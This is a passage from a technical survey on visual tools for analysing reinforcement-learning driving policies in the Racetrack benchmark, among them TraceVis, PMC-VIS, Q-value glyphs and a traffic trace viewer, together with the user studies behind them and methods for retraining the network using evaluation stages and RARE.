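provided that the car hits no wall and crosses no goal line during this move. For the braking car at x = 0 with velocity 2, keeping the same velocity for one move gives 0.36, compared with 0.0784 for braking. Applied to the narrow gap, the formula would show whether braking first really is safer for this network, which may also handle the following moves badly. It needs estimates for the velocities after the move, and the published data stop at 2 in each direction, so faster cars require new simulations.

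### How far the traces can be trusted

A crashing trace proves that a crash is possible, but not that the policy breaks a requirement such as "the crash probability is at most 0.05". In *Debugging of Dependability Models Using Interactive Visualization of Counterexamples*, Aljazzar and Leue define a counterexample to such a requirement as a set of failing paths whose total probability exceeds the limit. Their tool DiPro, described in a 2008 report, searches for the most probable failing paths first and adds them to the display as it finds them.

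The braking car can crash in three ways: the first two attempts to brake fail (probability 0.04); the first fails, the second works and the third fails (0.032); or the first works and the next three fail (0.0064). No single path exceeds the limit of 0.05, but the two most probable paths, which both begin with a failed first attempt, together reach 0.072 and form a counterexample.

DiPro enlarges each state in proportion to its share of the failing paths' total probability. The state x = 2 with velocity 2 lies on both paths and gets the full enlargement, while x = 3 with velocity 1 lies on only one and gets 44% of it (0.032/0.072). A rare crash therefore doesn't take up as much space as a common one, as it does in the stacked view.

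Sorting by final cell can also suggest the wrong causes. If a car enters a bend too fast, it may hit any of several wall cells depending on when an acceleration fails, so one mistake produces several groups of crashes. Cars that make different mistakes can also hit the same wall cell and be grouped together. Sorting the traces by the first failed acceleration, or by the speed at which the car enters the bend, would group the same runs differently. A cause that appears under only one way of sorting needs further checking.

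Even a complete set of traces does not show why the network selected a particular acceleration, because the files contain the selected action but not the values that the network calculated for the other eight. An analyst can see that the car accelerated too hard, but not whether the network calculated a much lower value for braking or almost the same one.

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) addresses a related problem mathematically. Given a run that fails to meet a requirement, its method assigns the states shares of responsibility that normally add up to 1. When the requirement is to reach a goal, an efficient version finds every state where control over that state alone would have been enough to succeed, and divides the responsibility equally among them, so four such states would get 0.25 each. This could help an analyst find the part of a long trace where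 the choices still mattered. However, the method considers which transitions are possible, not how probable they are, so it would not distinguish a safe alternative from one that succeeds only with luck.

The design of TraceVis also depends on Racetrack being small and two-dimensional. P(p, v, q) has six coordinates, two each for the start position, the start velocity and the final cell. Klauck considers it futile to show all six in one picture, so the user selects a start position, a start velocity or both. The track takes up two dimensions of the display, which leaves the third for probability, frequency or time. Aljazzar and Leue chose a two-dimensional display for their graphs because a three-dimensional view hides some parts behind others. In TraceVis, a tall bar can hide a smaller one behind it until the user turns the view.

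A second car would be much harder to handle. If it could start in as many configurations as the first, Barto-small would have about 30 million combinations instead of 5,473, and computing and storing the traces for all of them would be impractical. A controller whose state does not include a position would need a different layout. For networks that play Atari games, Klauck mentions work that clusters the states in space and time and uses the clusters to divide the policy into skills. The analyst then has to work out what each cluster means, whereas the location of a cell on a road map is obvious.

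### Evidence that the tool helps

The evidence that TraceVis is useful comes from its developers' own work with it, and Klauck reports no evaluation with other users. Her two observations, about cutting the corner and the narrow gap, show that someone familiar with the model can find specific faults, but not that a domain engineer would find the same faults, or find them faster than with heat maps and a text file.

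The most convincing examples are errors that the developers found in their own software. While looking at crash probabilities for different start velocities, they noticed that cars heading straight for a wall did not crash. The cause was a wrong initial value in the vehicle automaton, which they had introduced when they changed the model to export data for TraceVis. The simple heat maps could not have shown this. Another time, the crash probabilities from modes did not match the traces on the screen, which led them to a fault in the transfer of traces to TraceVis.

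The second comparison is easy to automate. The fraction of recorded runs that end in a crash should agree with the crash probability reported for the same start configuration, apart from statistical error if the two come from different batches. A script can check all 5,473 start configurations this way before anyone looks at a picture, and it will find discrepancies too small to see on the screen. This check would not have found the wrong initial value, because the probabilities and the traces would both have come from the same faulty model.

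### PMC-VIS and similar tools

Korn, Méndez and colleagues (2023) built a more general viewer, PMC-VIS, on top of the model checker PRISM. They cite TraceVis as an example of a tool that solves a problem in one field but does not transfer to others. PMC-VIS runs in a web browser and can display any MDP that PRISM can solve. Its values come from numerical calculation instead of sampling, and it shows all the available actions, not only those that a fixed policy chooses.

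PMC-VIS draws the MDP as a graph and shows only a few states at first. The user clicks on a state to reveal its actions and their possible outcomes. Solid lines mark the actions that the model checker found optimal for a chosen property, and dashed lines mark the others. A *parallel coordinates plot* next to the graph has one axis for each computed quantity and represents each state as a line crossing the axes at its values. The user can mark a range on an axis to keep only the states within it. In a model of a server system with 93,588 states, Korn and colleagues used the plot to narrow 84 possible initial configurations to the 3 with a high probability of finishing all tasks and low energy use.

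On a model with ten million states, PMC-VIS took less than a second to retrieve up to 5 states and a few seconds to retrieve 10. A single pane with more than 500 nodes still ran smoothly on a laptop. A fully expanded Racetrack graph can pass that size within three moves, because each state has up to nine different successors and the third move alone can add 729 states. The user would have to decide early which branches to follow, and the graph would not show where the walls are.

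The two tools could complement each other on a small track. TraceVis shows where a network crashes and what it does beforehand, and PMC-VIS could show which acceleration would have been optimal in a particular state of the trace. An analyst would have to transfer the state between the tools by hand and would need a PRISM version of the Racetrack model.

PMC-VIS is still under development. TU Dresden's *pmc-vis* describes a newer version with a linked editor, which annotates the model's source code based on the states the user selects in the graph. The page also lists an October 2026 paper on integrating other tools for explaining formal methods into PMC-VIS. PRISM 4.11, also from October 2026, can export an annotated copy of the complete model that results from following a computed strategy. This makes an optimal policy easier to examine in other software, although a neural network trained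 elsewhere must still be connected to the model separately.

The archive *TraceVis* (2020) holds version 1 of the tool's source code and data, and a demonstration video. CPEC still lists TraceVis alongside newer tools such as HyperVis, which displays counterexamples to requirements on how information flows in a system.

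## Showing action values and traffic, and testing whether users benefit

A trace in TraceVis contains the acceleration the network chose at each step, but not the action values it gave the other eight. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) presents a viewer that shows all nine values for every cell of the map. A 2025 viewer by some of the same researchers shows driving among other cars. Unlike the developers of TraceVis, both teams tested their viewers on other people.

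### One symbol for nine values

A *glyph* is a small symbol whose shape and colour represent data. The 2022 viewer draws a glyph on each free cell to show data for a car that starts there at a selected velocity. If the user selects several velocities, each free cell contains several smaller glyphs, and each glyph's position in the cell indicates its velocity.

The simplest of the three designs, *Chosen Action*, is a drop whose tip points in the direction of the acceleration with the highest Q-value. Colour also indicates the direction, so the map stays readable when the drops are too small to make out. If the network chooses the acceleration (0, 0), a black disc replaces the drop. On a map for cars at rest, a black disc means that the car never moves, so its goal probability from that cell is 0 and no simulation is needed.

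The *Q-glyph* shows all nine Q-values. Eight spikes around a circle represent the eight directions of acceleration, and a ring in the centre represents (0, 0). A spike points outwards if its Q-value is positive and inwards if it is negative, and its length and colour show the size of the value. A fine grid pattern marks the highest Q-value. If a car has a wall on its left and the goal on its right, a well-trained network produces long outward spikes on the right and inward spikes on the left. Two outward spikes of almost equal length mean that the network gave two accelerations almost the same Q-value, which a drop cannot show.

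*Directional Aggregation* condenses the nine values into one drop again. The viewer multiplies each acceleration vector aᵢ by its Q-value ωᵢ, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and averages the results:

d = (ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + … + ω₉a₉) / 9.

The drop points in the direction of d and gets longer as d does. An acceleration with a negative value therefore pushes the drop in the opposite direction. Averaging loses some information. If there is an obstacle ahead and the network gives equally high values to steering left and right and 0 to everything else, the two directions cancel and the result is a black disc. A network that rates all nine accelerations the same produces the same disc, although it has not learned how to get round the obstacle.

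The scaling of Q-values also affects what users see. All rewards in training lay between −100 and 100, and Groß and colleagues note that true Q-values must lie in the same range. The networks' predictions went only slightly above 100, but some fell below −1,500. By default the viewer therefore treats everything below −100 as −100, which makes a value of −1,500 look the same as a correct prediction of a crash. Users can instead divide by the largest absolute value. If that is 1,500, Q-values of 90 and 60 become 0.06 and 0.04, and the difference between a very good acceleration and a mediocre one is hard to see.

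The main advantage of glyphs over heat maps is speed, because the viewer queries each network only once per state. On a map called Maze, with 606 free cells, the viewer evaluated ten networks at 121 velocities in 3.2 seconds, which is about 733,000 queries. SMC needs about 461,000 queries for a single start state if it simulates 18,445 runs of 25 moves. An analyst can therefore use glyphs to look at every start velocity, whereas SMC would need more than a billion runs to do the same. However, the viewer calculates the distances to the walls and the goal in its own code, so someone has to check that the inputs it gives the networks match those used in training.

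### Why a Q-value is not a verified probability

Groß and colleagues interpret the Q-values as the network's confidence in each action. A high Q-value does not necessarily mean that an action is safe, because a Q-value is an expected return. Of the two hypothetical drivers compared earlier, the faster one had the higher return although it crashed in a tenth of its runs.

Moreover, the displayed number is only the network's prediction of this return, and no statistical guarantee limits its error. A prediction of −1500 is wrong by at least 1,400. Such an error may not affect the driving, since the policy uses only the ranking of the nine values, and an acceleration rated far too low may be a bad one anyway. Overestimates are more dangerous because the policy always takes the action with the highest of the nine estimates. It therefore tends to pick actions whose values are too high, much as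 the worst cell on a heat map tends to look worse than it is.

SMC avoids this problem because it counts the outcomes of runs in which the network drives. It can also test the Q-values. The analyst starts runs in the chosen state and compares their average discounted return with the Q-value of the acceleration the network selects there. If returns lie between −100 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 runs are enough to estimate the expected return to within 10 points with 95% confidence. To test the Q-value of one of the other eight accelerations, the simulator applies that acceleration on the first move and then lets the network choose the rest.

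*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar comparison in a viewer for reinforcement learning in general. The viewer can plot the value that a network predicted at each step next to the reward that the agent later collected. Metz and colleagues regard a discrepancy as a sign that the network needs more training in that part of the environment. A single run's return can also differ from the expected return by chance, so a gap is only meaningful if it appears in many runs.

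### Comparing several networks

The glyph viewer can stack the glyphs of several networks above each cell. In a *Train* stack, the layers show one network at different stages of training. In a *Hyper* stack, they show networks trained with different settings, such as the discount factor γ, and in a *Cross* stack, the networks differ only in the random seed. By default, the viewer orders the layers by number of training episodes, value of γ or seed. Users can also sort them by a score of their own, since the top layer is not necessarily the best network.

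Groß and colleagues tried all three on their own networks. On Maze, they compared the final network with the one after 70% of the training episodes. At several positions, mostly near the bottom of the map, the earlier network steered the car towards the goal while the final one left it standing still, so they concluded that the earlier network was the better choice. The glyphs were for cars at rest, so the final network certainly fails from the positions where it leaves the car standing still. But the glyphs do not show how often the car crashes under either network once it is moving, so the conclusion is less secure for the map as a whole.

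In the Hyper stack, 0.65 was the lowest γ at which the network learned anything, and at that value it reached the goal only from the cells with x = 1 or 2. This is understandable, since a reward of 100 ten steps away is then worth only about 1.3. Values below 0.95 or above 0.99 led to bad behaviour in most of the map.

To choose between discount factors (γ) of 0.95 and 0.99, Groß and colleagues looked at two cells in a dead end. The network, apparently the one trained with 0.95, chose an acceleration that led out, but the values of the other accelerations hardly differed. They took this as a reason to prefer 0.99. However, discounting alone can produce such small differences, so they do not necessarily show that the network is unsure. For a car 60 steps from the goal, a delay of one step lowers a perfectly accurate Q-value by about 0.23 with γ = 0.95 and by 0.55 with γ = 0.99. Both differences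 are practically invisible on a glyph that covers the range from −100 to 100. The choice of 0.99 may still be right, because with the smaller differences under 0.95, smaller prediction errors are enough to put the wrong acceleration first.

The Cross stack showed how much the random seed can matter. On River, a map with several goal lines, one network had first found the goal at the upper left and drove there from everywhere, even when another goal was closer. A network with a different seed generally drove to the nearest goal but stood still in some cells.

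### A test with 20 users

Twenty people who knew about MDPs, policies and neural network training also tried the glyph viewer, after reading a manual. They correctly answered 84% of the multiple-choice questions about single policies, such as where a policy was weak or undecided. They also used a Train stack to look for regions where the policy became worse with further training. They correctly identified 80% of these regions when given a list of candidates, and 95% of their answers were correct when they searched for regions themselves.

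Participants were asked which of nine values of γ was best, and 43% chose 0.95 while 38% chose 0.99. These percentages match 9 and 8 out of 21 answers, so one of the 20 participants may have named two values. Groß and colleagues accepted both choices because 0.95 was best for finding short paths and networks trained with 0.99 got stuck less often.

The participants also rated the viewer on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were mostly good, and the main difficulty was reading stacks. 55% of participants preferred the Chosen Action glyph, the only design that leaves out the Q-values, and 30% preferred the Q-glyph. Those who preferred the Q-glyph were mainly the more experienced users.

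The study shows that people with the right background can learn to read the glyphs in one or two hours. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they would have done worse with heat maps or a plain table of the nine values.

### Driving among other cars

A single car on a fixed track is far from real driving, so *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß et al., 2025) uses an extension of Racetrack with traffic. The environment, PGTG, builds random maps from tiles of 9 × 9 cells, such as bends and crossings. The car still chooses from nine accelerations. A route-finding algorithm marks the way to the goal, and the network only has to follow it without an accident.

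Other cars keep to the right-hand lane, move one cell per step and turn at random at crossings. The road surface also adds randomness. According to the PGTG documentation, each cell of ice sends the car in a random direction with probability 0.1 by default, and each cell of sand stops it with probability 0.2. A cell of broken road causes a flat tyre with probability 0.1, which limits the car's speed to 1 for the rest of the run. In *PGTG*, Meyer, Kuntz and colleagues (2026) have since presented the environment as a benchmark for reinforcement learning and tested current training methods on it.

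Gros and colleagues trained a network with deep Q-learning, starting with small maps of straight road without traffic and gradually adding difficulties. Each episode used a new map. Because the network receives only a fixed-size section of the map around the car, it can also drive on maps larger than those used in training.

This environment has far too many states for the earlier visualisations. In standard Racetrack, a given network's crash probability depends only on the car's cell and velocity. Here, the probability also depends on the other cars' positions and whether a tyre is flat. On a map with 500 road cells, ten other cars can be arranged in up to 500¹⁰ (about 10²⁷) ways.

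An analyst could still place the other cars at random and estimate one crash probability per cell, but that number would be hard to interpret. If a car comes the other way in one run out of ten, for example, a crash probability of 0.05 might be an average of 0.5 in those runs and 0 in the rest, when the road is clear. Gros and colleagues consider it very unclear how to extend the displays in TraceVis and the glyph viewer to traffic. They left the integration of SMC results to future work, which would first require a way to filter the traffic situations in each part of the map. Their viewer therefore uses recorded traces and picks out the moments when a collision was close.

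### Time to collision

The viewer measures closeness by the *time to collision* D, the number of steps until the car would hit another vehicle if both kept their current velocities. A crash has D = 0. A state is *critical* if keeping these velocities would lead to a collision, and the overview shows critical states with D from 0 to 3.

Suppose the car is at (2, 5) with velocity (2, 0), on the wrong side of the road, and another vehicle at (8, 5) is approaching with velocity (−1, 0). After one step they would be at x = 4 and x = 7, and after two steps both would be at x = 6, so D is 2. If the car now steers into the other lane, the predicted paths no longer meet and the state is no longer critical.

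D is a simple prediction that ignores what the policy is about to do, so a network that always swerves at the last moment produces many critical states but no crashes. The prediction can also miss a danger, because the other vehicles turn at random at crossings and one may turn into the car's path. Collisions with walls count only once they happen, with D = 0. A state in which the car can no longer avoid a wall is therefore not counted as critical, although the crash may be several steps away.

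On the map, each position with critical states has a circular glyph of four rings. The centre stands for D = 0 and the rings around it for 1, 2 and 3. The inner rings are enlarged because lower values of D are more urgent. The colour of a ring shows how many states with that D occurred at the position. When the user selects a glyph, the viewer lists the critical states at that position. For the selected state, it draws the predicted paths and marks where they meet.

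Colouring by the number of crashes makes busy places look dangerous. If 50 of the 10,000 runs through one cell crash there, and 20 of the 100 runs through another crash, the first cell's centre represents more crashes, although its risk per visit is 40 times lower. Dividing the number of crashes by the number of visits would correct this. The resulting fraction would describe only the policy and the traffic that produced the traces, and it would need a confidence interval, especially in cells with few visits.

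A parallel-coordinates plot next to the map, like the one in PMC-VIS, helps the user narrow the selection. Its axes include the car's speed, the number of vehicles in view, the distance to the wall, whether a crash followed, and D. Selecting D = 1 and "crash" keeps only the states one step from a collision that the car did not avoid. Switching to "no crash" shows the near misses at the same place, and comparing the two groups may suggest what made the difference, such as a higher speed.

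From any of these states the user can open the *trace view*, which shows the whole run as circles connected by arrows, with the other vehicles' paths in grey and a timeline for moving back and forth. Critical states are red, and irregular ones, where the car stands still, has a flat tyre or was affected by noise, are yellow. For the selected step, the view shows the car's velocity and acceleration and, if noise interfered, both the intended cell and the one where the car ended up. It can also number the cells the car crossed in a single step, which helps explain a crash with something between the start and end cells.

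### What the study with 68 students found

Gros and colleagues tested the traffic viewer on 68 students in two equal groups. One group used the full viewer. The other used a simpler display that showed the traces and marked noise, but left out the overview, the highlighting of critical states, the velocities and the actions. Both groups received an explanation of critical situations, with two examples, and could practise for as long as they liked.

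In the first part, which lasted 20 minutes, the students classified given situations. They had to decide whether a situation was critical and how it ended. For a crash, they also had to say whether it was avoidable, unavoidable or caused by noise, and for a near miss whether the policy or luck had prevented the crash. The study plan mentions seven situations, but the results cover six. The group with the viewer did better on all but one of the questions. None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.08 and 1.00. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the viewer made no difference at all.)

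This part does not show whether the viewer helps. With 34 students per group, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about 34 percentage points or more on a single question, for example 40% correct in one group and 74% in the other, so it would probably miss a moderate but useful benefit. The lead on five of the six questions is also weak evidence. If a fair coin toss decided which group led on each question, a given group would lead on at least five of the six with probability 7/64, or about 0.11.

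Some of the classes are also hard to tell apart. The paper describes one example as an unavoidable accident in one place and as an accident caused by noise in another.

In the second part, the students had 30 minutes to find one example of each of seven kinds of situation and explain why it fitted. Two experts marked the answers. The group with the viewer gave about 15% more correct answers, and 90.14% of its correct answers also had a correct explanation. Gros and colleagues call this share a 22% improvement over the other group's, which would be about 68% if they mean percentage points and 74% if they mean a relative increase. They report significance at the 99% level, and excluding participants with odd answers such as "the driver was asleep" did not change the results.

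The results may be less significant than reported. Gros and colleagues used chi-square and Fisher's exact tests, which assume that all answers are independent. But each student could give up to seven answers, and a student who understands the task well is likely to get several right. If each student's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the 238 possible answers in a group contain as much information as about 108 independent ones, and a p-value of 0.01 becomes about 0.08.

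Comparing one score per student would avoid the problem, and the reported effect sizes give a rough idea of what that comparison would show. They are measured with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Gros and colleagues found a medium effect for correct answers and a large one for correctly explained answers. By convention, a medium effect starts at a d of 0.5 and a large one at 0.8. If they calculated d from one score per student, these thresholds correspond to p-values of about 0.04 and 0.002 with groups of this size. The evidence would then be stronger for the finding about explanations than for the one about correct answers alone.

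A more basic problem is that the viewer displayed part of the answer. Students had to find critical situations, and the software coloured these red for one group. The other group had to work out velocities from successive positions, although any ordinary trace display could print them as numbers. The study therefore shows that students find labelled situations faster with the complete viewer than with a very sparse one. We can't tell from the study whether the four-ring glyphs, the plot, or simply the red colouring and velocity arrows helped.

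The intended users are domain experts who certify a policy or identify its shortcomings, but the participants were students recruited in lectures and in the computer science building. They may have had more practice with grids and software than a traffic engineer, and may have known less about which situations matter on a road. Neither part of the study asked them to approve or reject a policy. Someone can explain seven situations correctly and still misjudge how often a policy crashes, because the situations are single examples and the glyphs show counts instead of rates.

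A more direct test would be to give engineers several policies whose crash probabilities are already known from SMC, some above a required limit and some below it. Researchers would then count how many policies the engineers wrongly approve or reject with each display. Much of the preparation is done, because *PGTG Trace Viewer for Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behaviour* (2025) is an archive that contains the viewer, its source code and the materials of the user study.

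### Other viewers for reinforcement learning

Most visual analysis of reinforcement learning began with games. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2018) combined training statistics with displays of an agent's movements in Atari games, such as the paddle's movements in Breakout. Metz and colleagues object that this design supports only movement along one dimension. Their own viewer, VISITOR, places similar states close together on a plane, whatever the environment. This might suit traffic better than a road map, since it could group similar situations from different places, but the plane's axes have no physical meaning. In an evaluation with eight experts, the first participants made little use of this view and found it hard to interpret, and Metz and colleagues then added simpler versions. One task was to compare two agents in the game MsPacman and say which one to prefer. This is closer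 to an approval decision than anything in the 2025 traffic study.

Newer studies of explanations give participants different tasks. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) had users search for behaviours of a simulated highway driver in a debugging task, and compared this with fixed summaries of the policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) had each of 20 people use two kinds of summary, which reduced the effect of differences between people, and found that they answered questions about the agents' coordination better with the new kind. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) both ask participants to predict an agent's next action from a simplified policy, and to rate on a five-point scale how much they trust agents in video clips. The predictions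 can be marked right or wrong, but a high trust rating is a good result only if the agent deserves that trust.

Much of the new work on viewing traces in 2026 concerns software agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by writing code and running commands. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) converts agents' traces into graphs divided into problem-solving phases, and lets users compare successful and failed runs. *TraceView* (2026) lets users label the thoughts, actions and results of agents that repair programs, and the relations between them. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a long research task as a tree of the directions that the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Phases and goals have to replace the map cells used in Racetrack, because these runs share no map.

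## Using the results to retrain the policy

An analyst can use a heat map or a viewer to find where a policy fails, then train the network more in that area. The extra training helps only if a better policy would have avoided the failure, so the analyst should check that first.

### Avoidable and unavoidable failures

The braking car from the first section always crashes if it starts at x = 3 with velocity 2. Even if braking works, the car moves one cell and hits the wall at x = 4. No training can change this, so an engineer who wants fewer crashes has to keep the car from getting into that state.

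Most weak spots are partly avoidable. If the car starts at x = 0 with velocity 2 and brakes one move too late, its crash probability is 0.36 instead of 0.0784, so about 0.28 is avoidable and the rest comes from the slippery road. In general, the avoidable part of the failure probability in a state s is

V*(s) − V_π(s),

where V_π(s) is the probability that the policy π succeeds from s, and V*(s) is the highest probability that any policy could achieve. Researchers call this difference the *regret*.

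On small maps, a probabilistic model checker such as mcsta can calculate V*(s) exactly. *Policy testing* tries to identify avoidable failures without this calculation. In *Debugging a Policy* (2022), Steinmetz and colleagues call a state a bug only if another policy would do better from there. If a search program finds a better solution from the state, the state is a bug, even if that solution is not the best one. If an optimistic bound shows that no policy could do better, the state is not a bug. If neither happens, the method cannot decide. Their experiments used classical planning problems, where actions have no random effects, so a single better plan is enough to prove a bug. In Racetrack, the analyst would have to compare two probabilities.

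*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Enişer et al., 2022) compares a policy with itself on an easier version of the same problem. If the policy succeeds on the harder version and fails on the easier one, the failure was avoidable. In Racetrack, removing a wall makes a map easier, because a driver can ignore the gap and drive as before. Suppose a network reaches the goal with probability 0.9 on the original map and 0.7 with a wall removed. The best policy on the easier map must reach the goal with probability at least 0.9, so at least 0.2 of the network's failure probability of 0.3 on that map is avoidable. If each estimate may be off by up to 0.01, the avoidable part is still at least 0.18. A network can pass this test and still have avoidable failures, for example if it handles a bend equally badly on both maps.

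### Evaluation stages

The simplest way to use a heat map in training is to practise more where its values are low. Gros, Groß, Höller and colleagues (2023), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, describe an algorithm for this, which members of the group first published in 2021:

1. Train the network as usual for 10,000 episodes.
2. Pause, divide the possible start states into regions, and pick one representative state from each.
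3. Use DSMC to estimate how well the policy does from each representative. The result E lies between 0 (worst) and 1 (best).
4. Give regions with a low E more weight in training.
5. Resume training for 10,000 episodes, then go back to step 2.

In Racetrack, each free cell with velocity 0 was its own region, and the researchers ran ten stages, totalling 110,000 training episodes. The first 10,000 episodes came before any evaluation because an untrained network fails almost everywhere, so the estimates would be nearly the same for every region.

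E can be the goal probability or the expected return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Using the goal probability lets the requirement that matters influence the training, even though it would make a poor reward. But the network still learns from the old rewards, and the evaluation only changes which regions it trains in. Evaluation stages can therefore make up for too little training in a region, but not for rewards that favour the wrong behaviour. If the rewards favour a fast driver who sometimes crashes over a cautious one, as in the first section's example, extra training in the same place won't teach the network to be cautious.

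The evaluations also require a lot of simulation. The tolerance was 0.05 for each region, which requires 738 runs per region under the Okamoto bound. One stage on the Maze map, with 606 free cells, would then take about 447,000 runs, and ten stages would take about 4.5 million, roughly 40 times the number of training episodes. An evaluation run takes less computation than a training episode because the network does not learn from it. Still, the published comparisons use the same number of training episodes for each method and do not count the evaluation runs, which matters if simulation takes a lot of computation.

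### Changing the starts or the replayed experiences

Step 4 has two variants. *Evaluation-based initial distribution* (EID) changes where new episodes start. It selects region J with probability proportional to

(1 − E(J) + ε_p) · β(J),

where β(J) is the region's share of the original start distribution and ε_p is a small constant, 0.2 in the 2023 experiments. If two equally common regions have goal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their weights are 0.3 and 0.8, so 27% of the new episodes start in the first region and 73% in the second.

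In the 2021 version, which had no ε_p, a region with an estimated goal probability of 1 had a weight of 0. It received no more starts until the next stage, so the network could forget how to drive there. With ε_p = 0.2, a region with an estimated goal probability of 0 gets at most six times the weight of a region with an estimated probability of 1.

*Evaluation-based prioritised replay* (EPR) leaves the starts alone and changes which stored experiences the network learns from. Deep Q-learning saves each step of an episode in a *replay buffer*, as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws random records from the buffer to update the weights. EPR labels each record with the region where its episode started and draws it with a probability proportional to

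(1 − E(J) + ε_p)^α,

where the exponent α controls how strong the preference is. A mistake in a bend thus gives extra weight to entire episodes from the regions whose runs fail there, including their easy stretches.

EID collects new experience in the weak regions, whereas EPR can only reuse what is already in the buffer. EPR takes effect sooner, however, because EID's new episodes are sampled together with all the experience stored before the pause. In the Racetrack experiments, old records never dropped out, since the buffer could hold 100 million records and 110,000 episodes of at most 100 steps produce no more than 11 million. EID works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that allows a choice of start state, while EPR also needs a replay buffer.

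### Where evaluation stages helped

The researchers compared both variants with ordinary deep Q-learning and with a common form of prioritised replay, which favours records where the network's prediction was most wrong. They used Barto-big and River with a noise of 0.5, and Maze with a noise of 0.1 because its long, narrow paths already make it difficult. River and Maze have dead ends, where the car has to move away from the goal before it can get closer.

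When the return was the evaluation measure, its variance across cells fell by up to about 40%, most clearly on Maze. The average return also rose slightly, so the variance did not fall just because the good cells had become worse. Counts of the cells visited during training on River confirm that both variants concentrated on the critical parts of the map, while deep Q-learning spread its training fairly evenly.

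*DSMC Evaluation Stages* also covers two other learning algorithms. A *dueling network* estimates separately how good a state is and how much each action adds, and an *actor-critic* method learns the choice of actions directly, with a second network judging the results. The additional benchmark is MiniGrid, where an agent crosses a grid with six randomly moving obstacles. When the evaluation measured the goal probability, the results were mixed:

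| Learning algorithm | Task | Effect on the goal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | Maze, River | higher, mostly in the dead ends |
| Deep Q-learning | Barto-big | no gain |
| Deep Q-learning | MiniGrid | higher, especially in difficult areas |
| Dueling network | Maze | about equal overall, higher in the dead ends |
| Dueling network | MiniGrid | slightly lower overall with EID, higher with EPR |
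| Actor-critic | Barto-big | clearly higher |
| Actor-critic | River | about equal |

The researchers attributed the lack of improvement on Barto-big to its simpler structure. Even with evaluation stages, the actor-critic networks still performed far worse than the others because they solved the task only near the goal line.

These results are for the best of several trainings with each method, which favours methods whose results vary a lot. Suppose two methods produce networks with an average goal probability of 0.70, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05. The best of five networks will have a goal probability of about 0.72 with the first method and 0.76 with the second, although neither method is better on average. The 2021 experiments are more convincing in this respect because their results are averages over several trainings. They also showed improvements on Maze and River, with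 variance reduced by up to about 50%, and no improvement in goal probability on Barto-big.

### RARE: restarting from visited states

Evaluation stages need many possible start states. If every episode must begin on the start line, the evaluation covers only those few cells and cannot direct training to a bend halfway round the track. The bachelor's thesis *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart* (Müller, 2022) proposed saving some of the states the car visits during training and using them as additional start states.

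This idea became part of RARE, short for "regret and state restoration in evaluation-based deep reinforcement learning", which Gros, Müller and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2024. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the full description. RARE keeps an archive of visited states and starts some episodes from them. The simulator must be able to restore a saved state, as it must for importance splitting. If it cannot, a second policy has to bring the agent back to that state first.

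RARE archives only selected states. It can select states where the network's value predictions are inconsistent, that is, where the predicted value of a state differs greatly from the next reward plus the predicted value of the next state. Alternatively, it can select unfamiliar states. To find these, it trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, randomly initialised network. The imitation is poor for states that have rarely occurred in training. Before each evaluation, RARE reduces the archive to a fixed size, such as 151 states on Maze, in a way meant to keep states that differ from one another. It then uses DSMC to evaluate these states and the original start states.

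The archived states keep the velocity at which the car arrived, so RARE can evaluate and train the policy on a bend at realistic speeds, whereas the earlier evaluation stages started the car from rest in every cell.

RARE also changes the weights. Ordinary evaluation stages favour states with a low goal probability, even if no policy could do better there. RARE favours states with a high estimated regret,

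R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E_π(s),

where E_π(s) is the current estimate and E_best(s) is the best estimate from any earlier stage for a state close to s. If there is no earlier estimate nearby, E_best is 1.

Suppose the network reaches the goal with probability 0.48 from a narrow alley, where its best earlier result was 0.50, and with probability 0.75 from an open stretch, where its best was 0.95. Without the constant ε_p, ordinary evaluation stages give the alley about twice the weight of the open stretch (0.52 against 0.25), while RARE gives the open stretch ten times the weight of the alley (0.20 against 0.02) because there is much more to gain there.

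However, E_best is only the best result so far and can be well below V*. If the network has never learned to take a certain bend, its goal probability there is 0 in every stage. A state there gets the highest regret in its first evaluation, but its estimated regret is 0 from the second evaluation onwards, as if the failure were unavoidable. The constant ε_p ensures that some training continues there. RARE can also overestimate the regret when two neighbouring cells lie on opposite sides of a wall, because a good result on one side raises the estimate of what is achievable on the other.

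A further factor ensures that the network still trains on the original task. It multiplies the weights of original start states by 1 − ψ and those of archived states by ψ, where ψ is the average evaluation result from the original start states, limited to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. As the network gets better at the original task, more of the training moves to archived states. As with evaluation stages, there are two variants. RAREID applies the weights to the starts of new episodes, and RAREPR applies them to stored records.

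### Results against deep Q-learning and Go-Explore

Gros and colleagues compared RARE with deep Q-learning and Go-Explore, a method that also restarts from archived states but chooses the least visited ones more often. On one Racetrack map, the probability of reaching the goal from the start line was 0.50 with deep Q-learning, 0.65 with Go-Explore and 0.74 with RARE. RARE also did better than the other methods on Maze and Hansen-bigger, a map with a long route to the goal. On a version of River, RARE performed about as well as deep Q-learning.

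One MiniGrid task has moving obstacles, a door and about 30 billion states. Deep Q-learning never reached the goal during training on this task, with or without ordinary prioritised replay. Go-Explore and both variants of RARE did reach it, and RARE had a higher goal probability than Go-Explore. Restarting from visited states thus helps when a network would otherwise never obtain a reward. The network on Ring had a similar problem, with no success for about 17,000 episodes.

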